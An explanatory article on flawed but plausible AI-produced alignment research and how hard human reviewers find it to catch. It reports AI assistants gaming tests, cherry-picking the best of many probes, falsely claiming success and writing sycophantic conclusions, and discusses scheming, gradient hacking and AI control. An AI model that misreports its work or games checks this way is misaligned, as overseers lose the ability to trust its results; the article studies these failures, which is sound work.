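# Plausible but Flawed AI Research and the Limits of Human Checking

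## What flawed but well-meant AI research is, and why checking it matters

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude, now do a good part of the daily work of research. They write and run the code for experiments, analyse the results and draft the papers. Some of what they produce is plausible but flawed output, or slop, which is research produced without intent to deceive that passes a first reading but is wrong or worthless. The problem is most pressing in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because a leading proposal in that field is to let AI do most of the work.

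In everyday use, "slop" has a looser meaning. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, start from the Oxford Dictionary's definition, roughly machine-written material that people often regard as low-quality or inaccurate, and note that there is no agreed way to measure it. Their three professional editors read the same articles and short answers but agreed only weakly on which ones were slop. The editors objected mostly to flaws visible on the page, such as padding, irrelevance or a wrong tone. Slop in research is harder to spot. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, describes it as work that "looks fine at first glance".

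Wentworth contrasts slop with scheming. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. A scheming assistant might spoil an experiment on purpose, and guarding against that is a separate problem with its own methods. Some cases are less clear. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) complains of assistants that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they plainly have not. A false claim to have finished is deceptive in the ordinary sense, but it need not serve a hidden plan, and Bowkis and colleagues' definition leaves room for an AI that cheats on a test without scheming. Such behaviour therefore counts as slop here.

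### One study, four faults

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know whether a probe can tell when a language model lies, and asks an AI assistant to build and test one. A probe is a small statistical classifier that scores each answer for honesty, using the model's internal activity as it answers. The assistant collects both honest answers and lies from the model, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. It measures the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lie. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

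The assistant reports a score of 0.97 and wrongly concludes that the probe detects lies. The assistant had obtained the lies by instructing the model to lie and the honest answers by instructing it to be honest, so the probe only had to recognise the instruction. This is a confident error, a false claim made without any sign of doubt. The reviewer sees a high score on fresh answers, working code and a tidy chart. To expose the flaw, somebody has to collect honest answers and lies given under the same instruction and score the probe again.

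*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly that test on published probes. It had models play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs, then placed true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. On one model, Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, both worse than chance, while two others hardly changed. In a further test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. All but one of the earlier probes then scored below chance, which suggests that they had picked up something closer to obedience than to truth. People designed those probes, and an AI assistant that learned to do research from published work may well repeat their mistake.

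Back in the invented study, the researcher repairs the set-up and the score drops to 0.52. The assistant now has to find a version that beats 0.60. It tries forty probes, which read from different layers of the model and different words of the answer. It scores each on the same 50 honest answers and 50 lies and reports only the best score, 0.63. The assistant did measure that score, but the best of forty useless probes would score about the same. On a test that small, a useless probe's scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of forty independent tries is on average a little over two standard deviations higher, near 0.63. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the measure stands for. A reader of the paper sees only one probe, with a score above the target. Checking the log of the other thirty-nine runs or testing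 the probe on new questions would expose the flaw.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found this kind of selection in two open-source systems that take research from idea to finished paper. Both systems looked at the test results when choosing which experiments to report, and favoured strong test scores even where the training or validation results were weak. Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. Today's systems are much stronger than those two, but a finished paper still leaves out the runs that its author dropped. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports of cruder cheating, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5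 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work.

Suppose next that the assistant builds a better probe and tests it properly. The probe scores 0.82 on lies about geography but 0.55 on lies about what the model itself has just done, which are the lies a safety team cares about. The researcher has mentioned hoping to use the probe as a monitor. The assistant writes that it detects lies "across domains, with some variation", and recommends it. Every number in the table is right, but the write-up is sycophantic, meaning that it bends an answer or interpretation towards what the user seems to want. A reviewer with the same hopes may miss the problem because the table is correct and the conclusion is welcome. A rule that the researcher sets before the run, such as a minimum score for each kind of lie, would expose the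 flaw, as would a second reader who sees the table without knowing what the researcher hopes for.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) distinguish invented facts, which add falsehoods, from sycophantic answers, which select evidence that fits the user's existing belief. In their model, a person who reasons correctly from evidence selected this way becomes more certain but gets no closer to the truth.

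How easily a prompt can sway an assistant's conclusions is less settled. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a question that 73 human teams had already studied: whether immigration lowers public support for social policy. When the prompt told Claude Code to pick out supporting results, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. A milder prompt, which only gave the agents a researcher's anti-immigration views, did not change either agent's verdicts.

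Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got a different result on much the same question. Giving their agents one short paragraph stating a belief pushed the estimates apart by 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The results may differ because these agents had to fit a hundred models and report one, which leaves more room for choosing. A majority of three expert reviewers passed 31 of 40 analyses drawn from the whole study, which also covered three other questions. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a similar bias in commercial work. An agent that helps staff compare versions of a product on live users recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days in a number of sessions where the staff wanted a positive result.

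The last fault arises when the same mistakes are spread across more reports than anyone can check. The assistant repeats the probe study for every model and every kind of lie, and delivers sixty reports by morning. Six of them contain one of the flaws above. All sixty have the same clean format, and the reviewer has time to check ten with care. The chance that all ten are sound is about one in three, and a reviewer who finds a bad one still cannot tell which of the other fifty to distrust. Only more checking time, or a test quick enough to run on every report, would help. Miao and colleagues put one agent analysis at about 15 minutes and $1.68, so sixty would cost roughly $100.

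### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much a reviewer can catch depends on the kind of task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code that trains the probe, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether a piece of work meets them. A fuzzy task, such as judging research proposals, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten safety researchers to score proposals, then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's. Their preferences matched 53% of the time at first, where guessing gives 50%. After the researchers had talked in pairs, and counting only judgements they felt strongly about, the figure was 68%. On a further filtered set of proposal pairs, where Baig and colleagues put expert accuracy at 77%, the best AI model picked the experts' favourite 60% of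 the time.

Disagreement like that could be noise, which a larger panel would average out. Other fuzzy tasks are worse because human judgement on them errs in a consistent direction, so a larger panel would only agree more firmly on the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. One of their examples is deciding how much a test on a weak, safe model reveals about a far more capable one. Another is combining many results that share hidden assumptions into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next AI system is to be safe.

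The probe study contains all of these. The code is crisp, the choice of which lies to test is fuzzy, and the question of whether 0.82 on today's model means anything for a more capable successor is hard to supervise. The fuzzy part is also not cleanly separated from the rest. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, work that looks crisp is full of small judgement calls about what to look for and how to present it.

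Researchers have been working on scalable oversight, which refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had focused much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and had not made much progress.

### Handing over alignment research

In the 2023 AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, then at OpenAI, described a plan to train an AI to do alignment research at a roughly human level, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The motive is to speed up alignment research. Baig and colleagues, for instance, expect that AI progress may produce new risks faster than human researchers can deal with them.

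In the plan Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people and the current AI agents study the next model together and produce an overall safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys that model, which then helps assess its own successor. At first, the agents run experiments, while people set the targets and judge what the results mean. Later, the agents propose the research directions and draft more and more of the assessment, and people read their work much as a funding body reads reports from its grantees.

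In most sciences, missed errors are eventually corrected. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop it. The correction took a long time, but the delay caused no deaths. Charlie Griffin (2026) explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* why alignment may be different. Direct feedback is the most informative kind but can also be the most dangerous, as when a doctor learns that a drug fails because the patient has died. Poor benchmark scores eventually expose a bad idea for making AI more capable, but the direct test of an idea for making a superintelligence safe is to build the superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues argue from this difference that undetected errors could defeat the whole plan to automate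 alignment research.

Many mistakes in alignment research do get corrected in the ordinary way. For example, another team retested the published lie detectors on models that were freely available and safe to handle. The worry is limited to errors that survive until a developer relies on the flawed research to deploy a system so capable that there would be no second try.

By the end of 2026, AI is routinely used in this kind of research. Leike wrote in January that Claude was producing almost all research code for alignment work at Anthropic, where people had written most of it by hand a year before. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the reading of transcripts, which record what models do in tests. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep these tools. Academic groups use them too, often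 with tighter limits. Von Klinski and colleagues let AI write code and generate test questions for their lie-detector study, but they developed the ideas, designed the study and interpreted the results themselves. At least one author tested each piece of AI-written code, and a single author checked all 8,916 responses in the final set by hand.

Any estimate of how much time AI saves should include the hours people spend checking its work. What matters is the useful speedup, which is the number of sound results per hour of human work with AI compared with the number without it. If a person needs a day to check what an assistant wrote in ten minutes, the writing time hardly matters. Does checking limit the useful speedup, and in which kinds of research?

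## The view that undetected errors defeat delegated alignment research

On the most pessimistic view, relying on human checking risks more than slower progress in alignment research. A developer could hand the research to AI, review it carefully, find nothing wrong and then deploy a dangerous system. John Wentworth argued this in January 2025, in the post that contrasted slop with scheming, and Bowkis and colleagues developed a more detailed version in May 2026.

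### A lab that thinks it has succeeded

Wentworth criticised AI control, research on safety measures meant to work even when an AI tries to subvert them. He uses a deliberately simple model with two stages. The first is an early transformative AI, roughly as capable as a person and able to speed up research greatly. The second is superintelligence, which Wentworth expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody has already solved hard technical problems. Nobody knows how to solve them today, and supporters of delegation hope the early AI will. In this model, the early AI is unlikely to destroy anyone itself, and the main danger is that it fails to solve these problems without anyone noticing.

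In Wentworth's story, a lab builds the early AI, and its alignment team asks for a way to align superintelligence. The AI returns slop. The team members have spent their careers on current AI systems, so they have little sense of which arguments would hold for a far more capable one, and they cannot test the proposal without building the superintelligence they fear. They approve the proposal, and the lab implements it, lets the AI improve itself, and finds the mistake too late or never. Wentworth calls this the median path to catastrophe if labs keep behaving as they do now.

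Several variants end the same way. The AI may be sycophantic and produce clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work, or a researcher may see that risk, ask the AI to attack its own proposal or prove it safe, and get back arguments that persuade the team but contain a fatal loophole. Wentworth argues that an argument that convinces a few particular people is much easier to find than a real solution, so a search that stops at the first convincing argument will usually stop too soon. In another variant, somebody correctly concludes from examining the AI that it is not scheming, and wrongly takes this as a reason to trust its research. In other versions the team makes no technical mistake, but the lab's leaders may only want the appearance of safety work, or a large organisation may adopt a simplified version of a good solution and the simplified version doesn't work.

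Wentworth illustrates the problem with a screenshot of AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks, which show tiny birds with full, fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like this. People who have never seen a chick cannot easily tell the real pictures from the fake ones, and eventually someone has to look at a real bird. With superintelligence, researchers will not be able to make the equivalent check until it is too late. The analogy may be a little too strong, because a biologist who had never seen a peacock could guess from other species that display feathers grow in at maturity. Much of the dispute is over how much alignment researchers can similarly infer from weaker AI systems. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, answers that much of the empirical work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

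A more realistic model would have many generations of AI between today's systems and superintelligence. Wentworth thinks that this only repeats the problem. The last generation before superintelligence has to solve the alignment of superintelligence, the one before it has to make sure that its successor really does so, and so on back to the people who start the chain. Smaller steps should make each handover easier, but there are more of them. If each of ten handovers had an independent 5% chance of a fatal, unnoticed error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 40%. (That ignores the chance that a later generation catches an earlier one's mistake, which would bring the figure down.)

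Wentworth also does not expect much of what researchers learn about one generation of AI to carry over to the next. His example is a safety method that relies on reading an AI's written reasoning. If progress comes from letting models reason for far longer, the record may grow from a page of notes into something like the archives of a whole society. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of it, and a random passage would mean little out of context. Even someone who read the parts accurately might be misled about the whole, much as a charity's staff can talk sincerely about poverty all day while the charity achieves something else.

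### Would a capable AI know that its work was poor?

One commenter objected that an AI able to do good alignment research would surely recognise when its own work was slop. The commenter might write rubbish for a client who paid by the word and never read the result, but would still know it was rubbish. The commenter added that an AI that chose its arguments to win over particular researchers would have to think about their psychology as well as alignment.

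Wentworth replied with the example of a base model, a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. With the right prompt, a very strong base model could write research as good as the commenter's. With a different prompt, the same model would write what a mediocre researcher would write, because that is the most likely continuation. Predicting text doesn't require it to consider what a better researcher would have said. Wentworth also sees nothing in ordinary training that rewards an AI for working to avoid these failures, so it might understand all of them in the abstract and still not make the effort. This shows that ability doesn't guarantee good work, though developers might still be able to train a model to make the effort.

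Another commenter suggested that if AI systems solve old puzzles in physics or biology and make surprising predictions that come true, people will know that the systems can produce more than slop. Wentworth expected those successes, but he also expected the same systems to produce slop about alignment. Where work is hard to check, the people who grade it have consistent biases, and training on their grades favours answers that appeal to those biases over answers that are right. This can happen without a model studying anyone's psychology. He added that the most impressive results at the time were in mathematics and programming contests, where checking is easiest, and that AI work got sloppier as checking got harder. If he is right, a run of scientific breakthroughs would be weak evidence that an AI's alignment research is sound, and might lead people to trust it too much. Wentworth had a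 reservation about his extrapolation, because he thought that very capable AI would probably need another advance as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a new kind of system might have different faults.

Abram Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, described a similar pattern when he tried to use AI for mathematical research. The models talked fluently about established results, but when he asked for something new, one step in the proof would quietly assume what it was supposed to prove. The models reached the desired conclusion through a bad step, whereas he had expected a weak prover to write some valid steps and then get stuck. With better models, the bad step took him longer to find. AI has become far better at proofs since early 2025. A computer can also check proofs, unlike most arguments about alignment, so Demski could always ask for a computer-checkable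 version and count the proof as a failure if the AI could not supply one.

A critic of Demski's essay thought its scenario was incoherent. The critic argued that an AI that produces slop simply doesn't work very well, so its ideas for improving itself should also be slop, and it should never become superintelligent. Demski answered that developers can quickly test the short-term effects of a proposed improvement and easily discard the useless ideas. He said the problem is the ideas that seem to work at first and cause harm later.

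Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives an example of how gradual such testing can be. A company could train an AI to grow a virtual trading account, then a real one, and then the value of a whole firm. Each step is more realistic and riskier than the last, but even a reckless company could survive several failures and learn from them. A vague task, such as writing a good document on company culture, can eventually be judged by its effect on profit. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly argues that AI progress as a whole shows up in revenue and that developers can nearly always recover from failures. Alignment research may therefore fall behind even if AI speeds it up, because AI speeds up the competing work more.

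The critic also doubted that slop is worse than any other failure. If the early AI cannot solve alignment, the critic thought, people will build superintelligence whether it says something convincing and wrong or says "I don't know". Demski thought an admission of ignorance would be much better, but conceded that it would make no difference at a lab that ignored it. Wentworth's story therefore matters most for developers who would stop if they knew the problem was unsolved.

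### What Shlegeris disputes

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents of AI control, called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of the limits of control. He was not persuaded that control should get less than about a fifth of all safety research effort. A scheming AI could escape or sabotage research on a large scale, and he thinks preventing this is worthwhile on most views of the future. He considers getting useful research out of an AI that is not scheming a separate problem, which he also wants people to work on. His reply thus disputes what Wentworth's account of slop implies for priorities but leaves most of the account itself unchallenged.

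Another commenter applied made-up numbers to the two-stage model, giving humanity a 90% chance of surviving the early AI and a 1% chance of surviving superintelligence, or 0.9% overall. Spending on control that halves the early risk raises the total to 0.95%, while spending on alignment that raises the later chance from 1% to 2% brings it to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both are good value. Alignment's larger gain comes almost entirely from the assumed 1%. If humanity had a 90% chance at each stage, halving either risk would help by the same amount. Wentworth's low opinion of control research therefore depends on his belief that superintelligence is very likely to be fatal by default, and someone could accept everything he says about slop without sharing that belief.

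Shlegeris added that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI were also scheming. Wentworth answered that if both problems stayed at roughly their current level, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle. Eight months later, he wrote that they had found their real disagreement, over how likely and how fixable scheming is in early AI, and that neither had yet argued it through.

Shlegeris and Wentworth did get further on one method of checking, which was to ask an AI the same question twice. Shlegeris imagined asking an AI that might occasionally lie a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out. He would ask for its reasoning, then ask the question again in different words. An AI that made up its answer should find it hard to make up the same one again and justify it consistently. Wentworth replied that wrong answers are seldom random. There may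 be one natural mistake, or most experts in the field may share a false belief, and an AI that has learned from their approval could then give the same wrong answer every time with a good explanation. Shlegeris strongly disagreed that this problem would be very hard to mostly solve. Wentworth said he had only meant that it would take more than asking twice.

### From a false result to a false assessment

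Bowkis and colleagues break the story into claims that a reader can examine one at a time. In their plan, each agent helps assess its successor, and they assume that the first agent is not scheming. They set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the developer would at least know. They worry that an overall safety assessment will look good but be wrong.

The assessment must be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred agents assigned a 1% chance of scheming is actually scheming, and it must also show that the risk is low. Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A developer could stay calibrated by always reporting great uncertainty, but would then never have grounds to deploy anything. A developer could also always report a low risk by ignoring unfavorable evidence.

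A direct test would be too dangerous, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, probes, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must judge what a good result on such a measure implies about the real agent. That judgement is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, and Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent trained on human judgements to repeat human mistakes. They call the result an output-level failure, meaning a single piece of research that reaches a false conclusion. Reviewers are unlikely to notice the error, because they tend to share the belief behind it.

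People who hold this view expect errors to become harder to catch as agents improve, because more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments and there will be more kinds of misbehaviour to rule out. The errors may also spread. People currently choose the metrics that agents try to improve, as they did for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers. Once agents invent the metrics, a flaw in one will affect every later study that uses it.

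The evidence for this part of the argument is indirect. The aether and similar episodes show that whole fields can misjudge the evidence for decades, but they don't show how often alignment researchers do so. Bowkis and colleagues also point to false proofs, oversold results and cheating by current models, and they accept that people catch many of these errors fairly easily. The claim that later errors will be harder to catch is a forecast.

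### Ten good papers, one bad assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even when every paper behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, the idea that a trained assistant behaves like one of the characters the model learned from its training text. If that idea is wrong, all ten may be wrong together.

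An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Before reading the papers, the developer thinks the next agent is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Each paper has a 0.9 chance of reporting a good result if the agent is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is scheming. All ten report good results. A good result is three times as likely if the agent is safe, so if the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 3^10, or 59,049, to 1. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 0.0017%.

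Now let there be a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption. If they do, each of them would report a good result with probability 0.9 whatever the agent was like. A safe agent still has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of getting ten good results. For a scheming agent, the chance is

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035.

Nearly all of this comes from the second term, which covers the case where the assumption is false. The odds in favour of safety are now about 10 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 9%, more than 5,000 times the earlier estimate.

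| Papers, all with good results | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.41% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 9.1% |

After about five papers, further papers of the same kind add almost nothing. A separate test of the assumption would help far more. If it cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%. The ten good results raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, because any agent would pass broken tests, whereas a scheming agent would almost certainly fail at least one of ten working tests.

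The calculation is possible only because someone has identified the assumption and put a number on it. That number can be wrong, as it was in finance before the 2008 crisis. Analysts priced bundles of mortgages with models that estimated how often loans would default together, using data from a period when house prices had only gone up. When prices fell, the loans defaulted together far more often than the analysts had estimated.

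Research papers can be linked because the agents that write them share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data, because their reviewers share biases, or because the studies use the same methods and concepts. Bowkis and colleagues add that these links can change suddenly. For example, if an agent learned gradient hacking, which means steering its own training to keep its goals, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

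A developer could try to avoid the problem by asking an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from fields that already combine related judgements, such as forecasting and safety engineering. Some safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how uncertain claims depend on one another. Such a diagram would give the right answer in the ten-paper example if somebody knew to include the shared assumption.

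### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human researchers make hidden errors too, and managers already rely on work that they cannot fully check. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah compares using AI for alignment research at Google DeepMind to hiring a new employee, whose work may look good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it. Shah thinks the risks are more severe with AI, but doesn't think they require a wholly different way of thinking about the work. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons errors in AI research should be harder to find, and offer published evidence for parts of two.

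Bowkis and colleagues' central reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI on human approval far more intensively than any career trains a scientist, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people miss. For example, if a hundred draft papers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious errors and two of the subtle ones, nine errors get through. If the developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts until the obvious errors disappear, the next hundred drafts contain only the ten subtle errors. Reviewers catch two, and eight get through. The published work has barely improved, but the reviewers, who used to find eleven errors and now find two, will probably think it has improved a great deal. Real training would also remove some subtle errors and might add new ones that reviewers like, and Bowkis and colleagues do not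 measure the net effect.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect alien mistakes, which are errors that a person would be unlikely to make and so would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A reviewer could easily spot that leak, but subtler ones are possible. Bowkis and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024) as evidence that models can detect who wrote a text from faint clues. This supports the claim that a leak can happen through a channel no person would check, but it does not show how often research agents make such mistakes or how often reviewers miss them.

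At least some of the extra correlation between AI papers is real, because copies of one model have the same weights. No one knows how much more their errors overlap than those of human researchers, who read the same literature and often trained in the same few places. A developer could use models from several companies to reduce the overlap, although those models learn from much of the same text.

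A large volume of research makes the problem worse because an assessment built on thousands of papers has more possible links between them, and reviewers with that many papers to read will hurry. For the effect on reviewers, Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily. The review provides evidence about people, but it long predates AI that writes research papers.

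Their remaining reason, which is speculative, is that aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts people do not have, or on patterns an AI has learned from enormous amounts of data. In that case, no reviewer could find the error, however long they looked. A developer could refuse to act on any argument that nobody understands, but would then lose whatever such arguments had to offer.

One commenter thought the paper overstates the risk of false confidence and that slop mostly wastes effort. The commenter argued that people who know slop exists but cannot tell where it is will trust all AI research less, just as many programmers already want stronger evidence that AI-written code is correct. Millions of AI papers that look as good as human ones might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human papers would.

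Sensible people probably would react that way, but discounting each paper separately does not solve the problem of shared errors. In the ten-paper example, a cautious reader might decide that each good result favours safety by 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Ten such results would still multiply to 1,024 to 1, which implies a 0.1% chance of scheming, when the right answer is about 9%. Discounting alone would give 9% only if the reader treated each paper as favouring safety by about 1.26 to 1, which is close to ignoring it.

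### Two remedies, neither of them ready

If people consistently misjudge a task, their feedback cannot teach an agent to do it well. Bowkis and colleagues see generalisation and scalable oversight as two other ways to train agents for such tasks.

Generalisation means training an agent on tasks that people can score and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks that they cannot. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Predictions are easy to score, and an agent that makes good ones may have learned a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But it may only have learned to predict a bad test. For instance, an agent trained to predict the scores of most of the lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined would probably learn about obedience rather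 than honesty. People would have to judge the agent's experiments to find out whether the skill had carried over, but they turned to generalisation because they could not judge such experiments reliably.

Some people expect the problem to shrink as developers train models on a wider range of tasks with checkable answers. They point out that models already write well, even though good writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers can train for good writing directly because people can recognise it, so this success is weak evidence about tasks where people's judgement fails. They are less worried about the change from training conditions to real use, because a developer can keep training the agent on real cases. They think generalisation still needs either a theory good enough to predict when a skill will carry over or an independent way to judge the final task.

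Scalable oversight is supposed to provide that independent judgement. In its simplest forms, developers improve human review by choosing and training reviewers carefully, making agents point out the decisions that matter most, or using structured methods of group judgement. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough. More ambitious proposals break a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim, and proponents hope that a human judge can settle it by ruling on a single crucial point.

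Some of the smaller questions are still hard. For example, a judge might have to decide how much they can learn about the next agent from an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model. Existing methods rely on a person being able to answer each question clearly and correctly, but experts may well disagree on this one, and a wrong answer could invalidate the assessment. Splitting up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

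The other difficulty is recombining the answers. Debate treats a claim as the conclusion of a deductive argument, which holds if every step does. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. A judge could correctly rule that each of the ten papers, taken alone, makes safety more likely, and still arrive at 0.0017% by multiplying the results.

For now, Bowkis and colleagues mainly propose experiments. Researchers could test oversight methods on questions that specialists can answer and novices cannot, or on finished research projects that are too recent for the agent to have seen in training. One team could have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest asking an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have time to check them properly and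 fewer links between papers to work out. A separate agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the condensed set would score well if the predictions were accurate. This method might not expose an error that all the original papers share, because a condensed set that corrected the error could score worse than one that repeated it.

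## The view that sound research can be recognised by people who could not produce it

Other researchers agree that AI will produce some slop but expect people to catch enough of it for delegation to work. One of their reasons is that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. A football fan who could never play professionally can still see which side is winning, and a customer who couldn't build a phone can compare two of them. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used similar examples to make this argument in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

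Leike wanted AI to produce most alignment research so that people could spend their time evaluating it. To start, they would need only an AI good enough to speed up the research, not a complete solution to alignment. They would throw away any of its work that they could not rigorously check.

Leike's closest evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would agree about 63% of the time. The reviewers therefore did somewhat better than chance, with about a hundredth of the effort of writing a paper. But their agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since both committees could overlook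 the same fault. Leike claims only that judging whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does.

He adds that if alignment research were as hard to check as to produce, the field would be in trouble even without AI. A person who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked, so every developer would have to find one independently. This is a good reason to think that researchers can judge each other's work to some extent, but a weaker reason to think that they can judge an AI's.

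### When checking is harder

Leike himself mentions some exceptions. For instance, signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. John Wentworth thinks the exceptions matter more than the rule. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he traces the usual intuition to NP, which is roughly the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show how common such problems are.

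Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone who can program can do this in one line. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

One commenter replied that this hardly matters to someone who is delegating work, because a client who receives a program too tangled to judge can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Another commenter's example shows how much this can help. It takes seconds to multiply the primes 89 and 97 and get 8,633, but someone given only 8,633 has to search for factors to find out whether it is the product of two primes. For a number with hundreds of digits, that search may be hopeless, whereas the check is easy if the worker has to hand over the factors too.

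Leike's plan depends on demanding evidence. He imagines an AI that writes code based on only a hunch that some number is prime. A second AI points out the gap, and people reject the code even though the hunch may be right. Rejecting such work discards some good research, which slows progress but does not make anyone falsely confident.

The rule only helps if bad work looks unclear. Wentworth answered that an adversary would search for work that seems clear but is wrong, which would fool both the client and the client's tests. The same can happen with an AI that isn't an adversary if its training rewards whatever reviewers approve.

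### A sudoku, a website and a food supplement

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. A solver may try many combinations, but a checker only has to confirm that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. A completed grid that passes this check has no hidden flaw, because the rules fully define a correct solution.

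Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see that it works. This is true of the parts a visitor can see. In a comment on his own post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers a client who hires a contractor to write part of an app. The client can try the app but cannot easily tell whether the code has a security hole. Software can prove that code has stated properties, but somebody has to state the right ones. The client has to rule out holes everywhere, because an attacker needs only one.

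Food supplements are even harder for buyers to judge. Leike notes that supplements often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient they claim, and some are contaminated. Detecting these problems takes expensive laboratory equipment. Most buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel, and low-quality products are widespread.

Wentworth suspects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a fault that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for the fault, so manufacturers have no reason to remove it. He expects people who delegate alignment research to have the same trouble, because they don't know what to pay attention to. A commenter answered that buyers have limited time, and that looking closely at a popular product more often reveals clever features they had missed. A fridge with an annoying fault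 still keeps food cold, so the comparison is most worrying for research in which one fault can ruin the result.

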